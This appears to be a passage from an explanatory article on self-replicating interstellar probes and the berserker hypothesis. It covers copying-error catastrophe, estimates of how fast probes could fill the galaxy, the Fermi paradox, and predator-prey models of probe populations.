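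A factory with full closure also has to make copies accurate enough to make good copies themselves. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that a sensibly designed probe will eventually fail at this. The idea comes from research on ageing. A cell's ribosomes make the proteins for new ribosomes, so a faulty ribosome may build worse ones. Biologists showed in the 1970s that below a critical accuracy the faults multiply until the cell can no longer make proteins (an error catastrophe), while above it the error rate settles at a steady level. Living cells normally stay above this threshold.

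Suppose each factory adds an error of 1 per cent and retains half of its parent's error. The total rises from 1 per cent to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If each factory instead multiplies its parent's error by 1.1, the error grows without limit.

Kowald's model assumes that each generation of probes works only 95 per cent as well as the one before, so generation n works at a level of S = 0.95ⁿ. Building a copy takes 425/(S − 0.1) years, and copying stops when S falls to 0.1.

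| Generation | Level of function | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | never |

With stars five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. A sphere of that radius around the Sun is a small part of the galaxy, but it contains very roughly 200,000 stars, so a line of berserkers could do enormous damage before reaching an error catastrophe.

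Kowald argues that nobody would want better probes, not that they are impossible. Quality control takes time and extra equipment, while the builders have limited resources and live for a few thousand years at most. They would prefer a probe that explores the nearest stars quickly to one that still copies itself perfectly long after they are dead.

Ellery replies that the probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If 99 per cent of copies are free of errors, only 37 per cent of lines are still error-free after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even if every error is fatal, a population in which each machine builds two copies still grows by a factor of 1.98 per generation. This is a good answer to accidents that ruin some copies and spare others, but not to Kowald's model, in which every probe declines at the same rate, leaving no healthy line to take over. Real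 manufacturing varies more than that, and the best-made probes would copy themselves soonest, which should at least slow the decline.

Ellery also recommends error-correcting codes, which add redundant data to the description so that the machine can find and repair mistakes in it. On their own, these codes don't solve Kowald's problem either, because his errors arise in cutting and welding, even when the description is perfect. Ellery's better answer is precise measurement and calibration. A probe can check its parts against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same in every generation, so it does not have to rely on its parent's worn gauges. Human toolmakers have repeatedly used crude machines to build more accurate ones.

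The argument therefore depends on the assumption that builders will always choose an accuracy below the critical level. This assumption about motives is doubtful for weapons, because a species at war might want machines that go on fighting after its own defeat, and a single such species would make the assumption false.

### Errors that stop a machine and errors that change it

If the errors are not fatal, the 37 per cent is the share of machines that remain unchanged. Suppose one copy in a hundred has a heritable change in its payload, such as its order to kill. After 100 generations no line has died out, but 63 per cent of the machines carry at least one change. Fatal errors disappear with the machines that carry them, so a berserker's builders would have more reason to worry about changes to the payload.

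Error correction works well for copying the machine's description. If copying gets one bit in a billion wrong, a description of 272 billion bits picks up about 272 errors every generation. If the machine instead keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error survives only when at least two copies have the same bit wrong. Provided that the errors are independent, this happens about once in 1.2 million generations. This takes three times as much memory, though more efficient codes need less.

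The codes can only preserve what the builders wrote, so every generation inherits any ambiguity in the order. Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations, like the limit on how many times many human cells can divide. A counter that stopped a doubling population after 20 generations would hold it to about a million machines, but builders who wanted to destroy all life would have no reason to include one.

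Learning is harder to reconcile with a fixed order. The NASA team pointed out that a parent could revise its program during its lifetime and still give its offspring only the original. That would be the safest choice for a berserker's builders, but each new machine would have to start with the builders' tactics, however old, and relearn everything else.

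## Deadly probes as an explanation of the silent sky

If somebody in the galaxy solved the problems of closure and accurate copying long ago, their probes would have had time to reach every star, including ours. But nobody has found a probe here or picked up a signal from another civilisation, a puzzle astronomers call the Fermi paradox. One proposed answer, known as the deadly probes scenario or berserker hypothesis, is that we see no other civilisations because self-replicating probes destroy them.

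### Time enough to fill the galaxy

In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from other worlds on Earth, and argued that long-lived civilisations would have had ample time to get here. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) describes how the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened this argument with von Neumann's machines. A civilisation would only have to build the first probe, because the probes would then copy themselves. Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist. Freitas and Merkle point out that people often wrongly credit him with inventing such probes, although Freitas had already analysed one.

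Tipler expected explorers to cover the Milky Way within about 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) collects estimates from Hart, Tipler and Eric Jones that range from 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so even the longest estimate is only 3 per cent of its age.

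An independent calculation with Freitas's probe gives a figure inside that range. The probe takes about 1,050 years to cross six light years and build its first offspring. If the population doubled in that time, 37 doublings would produce more than one probe for each of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars, in under 40,000 years. Spreading across the galaxy would take longer, because crossing 100,000 light years in steps of six takes about 17.5 million years. The probes spend 95 per cent of that time building, so faster ships would make little difference. Even probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could have reached every star in about two billion years, according to a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright reported by Centauri Dreams.

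Wiley also estimates how many probes should be in our solar system now, by multiplying four numbers:

- the societies that have ever arisen, counting each colonised star separately (100,000 to ten billion)
- the share of them that send out self-replicating probes (at least a tenth)
- the number of missions each one launches (one to ten)
- the share of the galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth)

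The estimate ranges from 100 to 100 billion probes. It depends heavily on the assumed number of societies, which the two sides disagree about. With ten societies instead of 100,000, the low estimate falls from 100 probes to 0.01.

### Would anyone dare to build them?

Tipler's argument fails if nobody builds the probes. In March 1982, readers replied in Physics Today that something can be possible without being inevitable. One thought we are no better placed to theorise about alien societies than Aristotle was about physics. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) summarises the objections that the machines might turn on their makers and that radiation might alter their programs.

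Carl Sagan and William Newman developed this into a full reply in 1983. They argued that the probes would endanger both their makers and everyone else, so any civilisation wise enough to build them would choose not to. A mutated line might exceed its limits and keep copying itself until it had consumed much of the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did.

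Because the galaxy is so old, how fast a probe copies itself matters less than whether it ever stops. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and the structure of Freitas's probe weighs 560,000 tonnes. If every asteroid were usable, 42 doublings would turn the whole belt into probes. That would take 42 years at one doubling a year, or 42,000 years at one doubling every thousand years. At either rate, an unrestrained probe that arrived in the age of the dinosaurs would have left no asteroids.

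Tipler had already answered that engineers could build in checks that keep a mutant probe from working. Wiley compares the risk to cancer. Filling the galaxy takes about a hundred billion copies, or roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. If copying a probe were as safe as copying a cell, the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy would be 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer. But nobody knows whether a starship factory could copy itself as safely as a cell does, and probes that kept replacing their losses would make many more copies than one per star.

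Wiley lists three ways a runaway could begin: a malevolent civilisation releases it deliberately, a young civilisation builds it recklessly, or an advanced civilisation builds a brilliant explorer that goes wrong. He dismisses the first because neither Tipler nor Sagan and Newman had it in mind. But that case matters most for berserkers because it is the closest of the three to Saberhagen's story, and better error correction would only make a probe designed to kill more dependable.

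Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives a newer answer to Sagan and Newman. He argues that once AI can run mines and factories away from a civilisation's home planet, probes become so cheap and useful that some civilisations will send them out. He treats the danger as a reason to limit copying rather than abandon it. In his scenario, a civilisation launches one 10-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, to targets within 100 light years. Each successful probe makes two or three more, under regular audits, and the builders can still shut any of them down. Within a few million years there are between a million and a billion probes.

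These controls are less secure than they sound. Even if each probe makes only two copies, 10,000 probes become more than a billion after 17 doublings, so something has to stop the later generations. A shutdown order takes a century to travel 100 light years, and no one can send it if the builders are dead. Ivliev's probes are also 44,000 times lighter than Freitas's factory seed, so it is unclear how they could build anything. He says that partial copying and scavenging would be enough, but does not design a probe that works this way.

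Ivliev's case against universal restraint is stronger. Civilisations need not share values, so one exception is enough to undo the restraint of all the others. The same reasoning makes a berserker more likely, because it also needs only one builder. Ivliev concludes, however, that no old civilisation with such an industry arose close enough to reach us, which would explain the silence without berserkers.

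### Why Brin took deadly probes seriously

In *The 'Great Silence'*, the astrophysicist and science fiction writer David Brin (1983) reviewed the explanations for the silence. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the fractions that acquire planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by how long a civilisation lasts. Most explanations make one of these factors very small or suppose that aliens stay at home. Brin found that the deadly-probe explanation requires neither assumption. Life could be common and starflight practical, and the sky would still be silent if probes destroyed each civilisation soon after it discovered radio.

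The scenario also satisfies two of the principles Brin used to judge explanations. The first is that civilisations will differ unless something forces them to be alike. The idea that all aliens lose interest in travel fits this poorly, since a single exception would undermine it, but deadly probes would silence the exceptions too. The second is that the galaxy should look much the same over long periods. An explanation in which the first travellers are about to arrive puts us at a very special moment, while a galaxy patrolled by deadly probes could stay silent for billions of years.

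IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis* quotes Brin as saying that the release of deadly probes "need only happen once". The probes copy themselves, so they can outlast and outnumber their makers. Brin supposed that perhaps one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid or hates outsiders. If 10,000 civilisations had arisen independently, the chance that at least one was like this would be about 63 per cent. With 100,000, it would be more than 99.99 per cent.

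But one release of deadly probes is enough only if they work, keep working and defeat whatever they meet. Brin also considered friendly probes that help young civilisations survive. If those reached most of the galaxy first, a single deadly lineage might not last long.

Brin's popular account *Xenology* distinguishes two kinds of deadly probe. The first is Saberhagen's berserkers, which a civilisation might let loose by accident. The second comes from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. A paranoid species fills the galaxy with probes that listen for new radio traffic and then home in on it with powerful bombs. The difference matters because our own survival is much stronger evidence against one kind than the other.

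### Why are we still here?

Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to the scenario. Their 2013 poster for an astronomy meeting, *Hunters in the dark*, concluded that probes able to destroy civilisations elsewhere would very likely have destroyed us already, even if they copied themselves slowly. The astronomer David Kipping makes a similar argument about what he calls artificial infections, which include self-replicating machines. According to Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, if destructive infections start at some steady rate, most of the universe should be infected by now, yet we exist.

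The strength of this objection depends on what attracts the probes. An independent calculation gives a limit for probes that wait for radio signals. For each light year of distance, a signal takes one year to reach the probe, and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten years to reach Earth, for a total of 11 years. Earth has been broadcasting for about a century, so only probes within about nine light years could have arrived.

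| Speed of the probe | Years from signal to arrival, per light year | Reach after a century of radio | Other star systems within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 101 | 1 light year | none |
| 10% | 11 | 9 light years | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 33 light years | roughly 300 |
| Almost 100% | 2 | 50 light years | roughly 1,000 |

Our survival is only weak evidence against deadly probes that travel at a tenth of light speed. If one star system in ten had a working probe, there would be about a 48 per cent chance that neither our own system nor the six nearest had one. Brin jokes that it is too late to call back *I Love Lucy*, which first aired in 1951. A probe at Tau Ceti, 12 light years away, that set out when it received the broadcast would not get here until the 2080s.

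The claim that there is a deadly probe in every system is much harder to defend. A probe near Neptune would have picked up our radio signals within hours and, at Voyager's speed, could have reached Earth in less than ten years. So either the probes are sparse, or the nearest one is broken or has some reason to wait.

The probes cannot be too sparse either, or their victims would have time to send out probes of their own. Wiley guesses that a civilisation could build self-replicating probes within 200 to 500 years of becoming technological, and he dates our own start to about a century ago. At 11 years per light year, a deadly probe would have to be within 18 to 45 light years to arrive first. Brin's scenario therefore still works at this speed, but only if the nearest working probe is between nine and about 45 light years away. Our survival for another 400 years would count heavily against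 the scenario.

Waiting for radio signals cannot explain why Saberhagen's machines would have left Earth alone, because their order is to kill all life. Earth's air has had plenty of oxygen for roughly 400 million years, and a distant telescope could detect it as a sign of life. Even from the far side of the galaxy, a berserker travelling at a tenth of light speed could have seen the oxygen and arrived within 1.1 million years. It would not need a telescope if its copies visited every star, which would take at most 300 million years by the estimates Wiley collected.

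Berserkers might have already reached Earth and failed to wipe out its life. IFLScience reports that Brin linked Earth's mass extinctions to the time civilisations would need to spread berserkers. In *Xenology*, however, Brin blames the death of the dinosaurs on alien settlers who ruined the planet and perhaps fought each other, and he ranks even that explanation near the bottom of his list. A berserker would be a poor explanation in any case, because plenty of life survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, and a machine programmed to destroy all life should have gone on to kill the rest.

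A defender of the scenario can reply that only survivors can ask why they survived. If berserkers had sterilised all but one living planet in a million, the inhabitants of that planet would still be alive. This reply helps Benford's version, in which every civilisation is young and a century of radio is normal. It helps Saberhagen's version less, because it remains unclear why machines that sweep the whole galaxy have missed a planet with such an obvious sign of life for so long.

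### Probes that hunt other probes

The deadly-probe hypothesis must also explain why we see no harmless probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutation might explain this without anyone intending harm. Some probes would evolve into predators that take others apart for material, which would keep the number of other probes down. These predators differ from Saberhagen's berserkers because they hunt machines instead of living things, but they are relevant to whether one kind of machine could eliminate another.

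Wiley doubts that predators could catch enough prey. The original probes spread outwards from their home star in all directions at full speed, and chasing one between the stars is nearly hopeless. They have to stop to build copies, but so do the predators. Predators that arise east of the home star would not catch the probes heading west before they reached the edge of the galaxy. At most, the predators would create a shadow, a region behind them that the original probes never visit. If predators arose in many places around the home star, they could confine the original probes, but probes from other civilisations might still reach the regions beyond.

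This holds only while the predators spread no faster than their prey, and the speed of their ships has little effect on that. If the prey were Freitas's probes, and the predators saved 500 of the 1,050 years that each step takes by using finished parts from their victims, the predators would spread almost twice as fast. Starting 2,000 light years behind the far edge of the expansion, they would catch up in about 385,000 years, by which time the edge would have moved only another 2,200 light years. Wiley's argument therefore works against predators that build from raw material at the same rate as their prey, but it is weaker against scavengers.

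Two later models adapt the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits, to describe what happens once predator and prey probes meet. In these equations, prey multiply on their own, while predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) puts such a system at each of 500 stars and lets probes travel between neighbours. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) leaves out the spatial layout but lets predators build copies from raw material as well as from prey.

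| | Forgan | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original probes gain from | copying, up to a limit at each star; arrivals | copying, with no limit |
| Original probes lose from | predators; departures | predators; mutation into predators |
| Predators gain from | eating probes; arrivals | eating probes; raw material; mutation |
| Predators lose from | breakdowns; departures | breakdowns |
| Outcome | both kinds survive | the originals die out and predators multiply |

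In Forgan's basic run, each star can support 20,000 original probes. The numbers of original probes and predators rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years, then settle down. For a single isolated star, his equations balance at about 1,000 original probes and 430 predators. That is 95 per cent fewer original probes than the star could support, but still far too many machines to explain why we see none. When Forgan varied the growth rates, the population limits or the movement between stars, the populations often kept fluctuating, but large numbers of original probes survived.

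The rates are guesses, and predators that could live on scarcer prey would leave fewer original probes, but that alone would not empty the sky. In Forgan's equations, the equilibrium number of predators depends mainly on how fast the prey copy themselves and how efficiently a predator kills. Even if the prey fell to one per star, there would still be about 450 predators. The sky would empty only if both populations became small enough to die out by chance, which the equations do not represent.

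Chen and colleagues object that the predators in Forgan's model starve without prey. A mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids, so predators in their model keep multiplying whatever happens to the prey, until they kill the original probes faster than those can copy themselves. The originals die out, but the predator population grows almost as fast as the originals would have grown alone. The model lets every predator meet every probe, so it probably overstates how easily the originals would die out in a real galaxy. Correcting this would not support Chyba and Hand's explanation, because surviving originals would only add to the number of probes we ought to see.

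Chen and colleagues also advise designers to keep a probe's ability to recognise its own kind separate from its ability to gather material. Linking the two, so that a probe stops gathering material once it has mutated too far to recognise its own kind, may seem sensible, but it makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both. The result would be a predator that feeds only on the original probes and holds the whole population back. If the functions are separate, any predator can also live off rock and go on spreading. That suits someone who wants as many probes as possible, but it would remove one of the few limits on the spread of berserkers.
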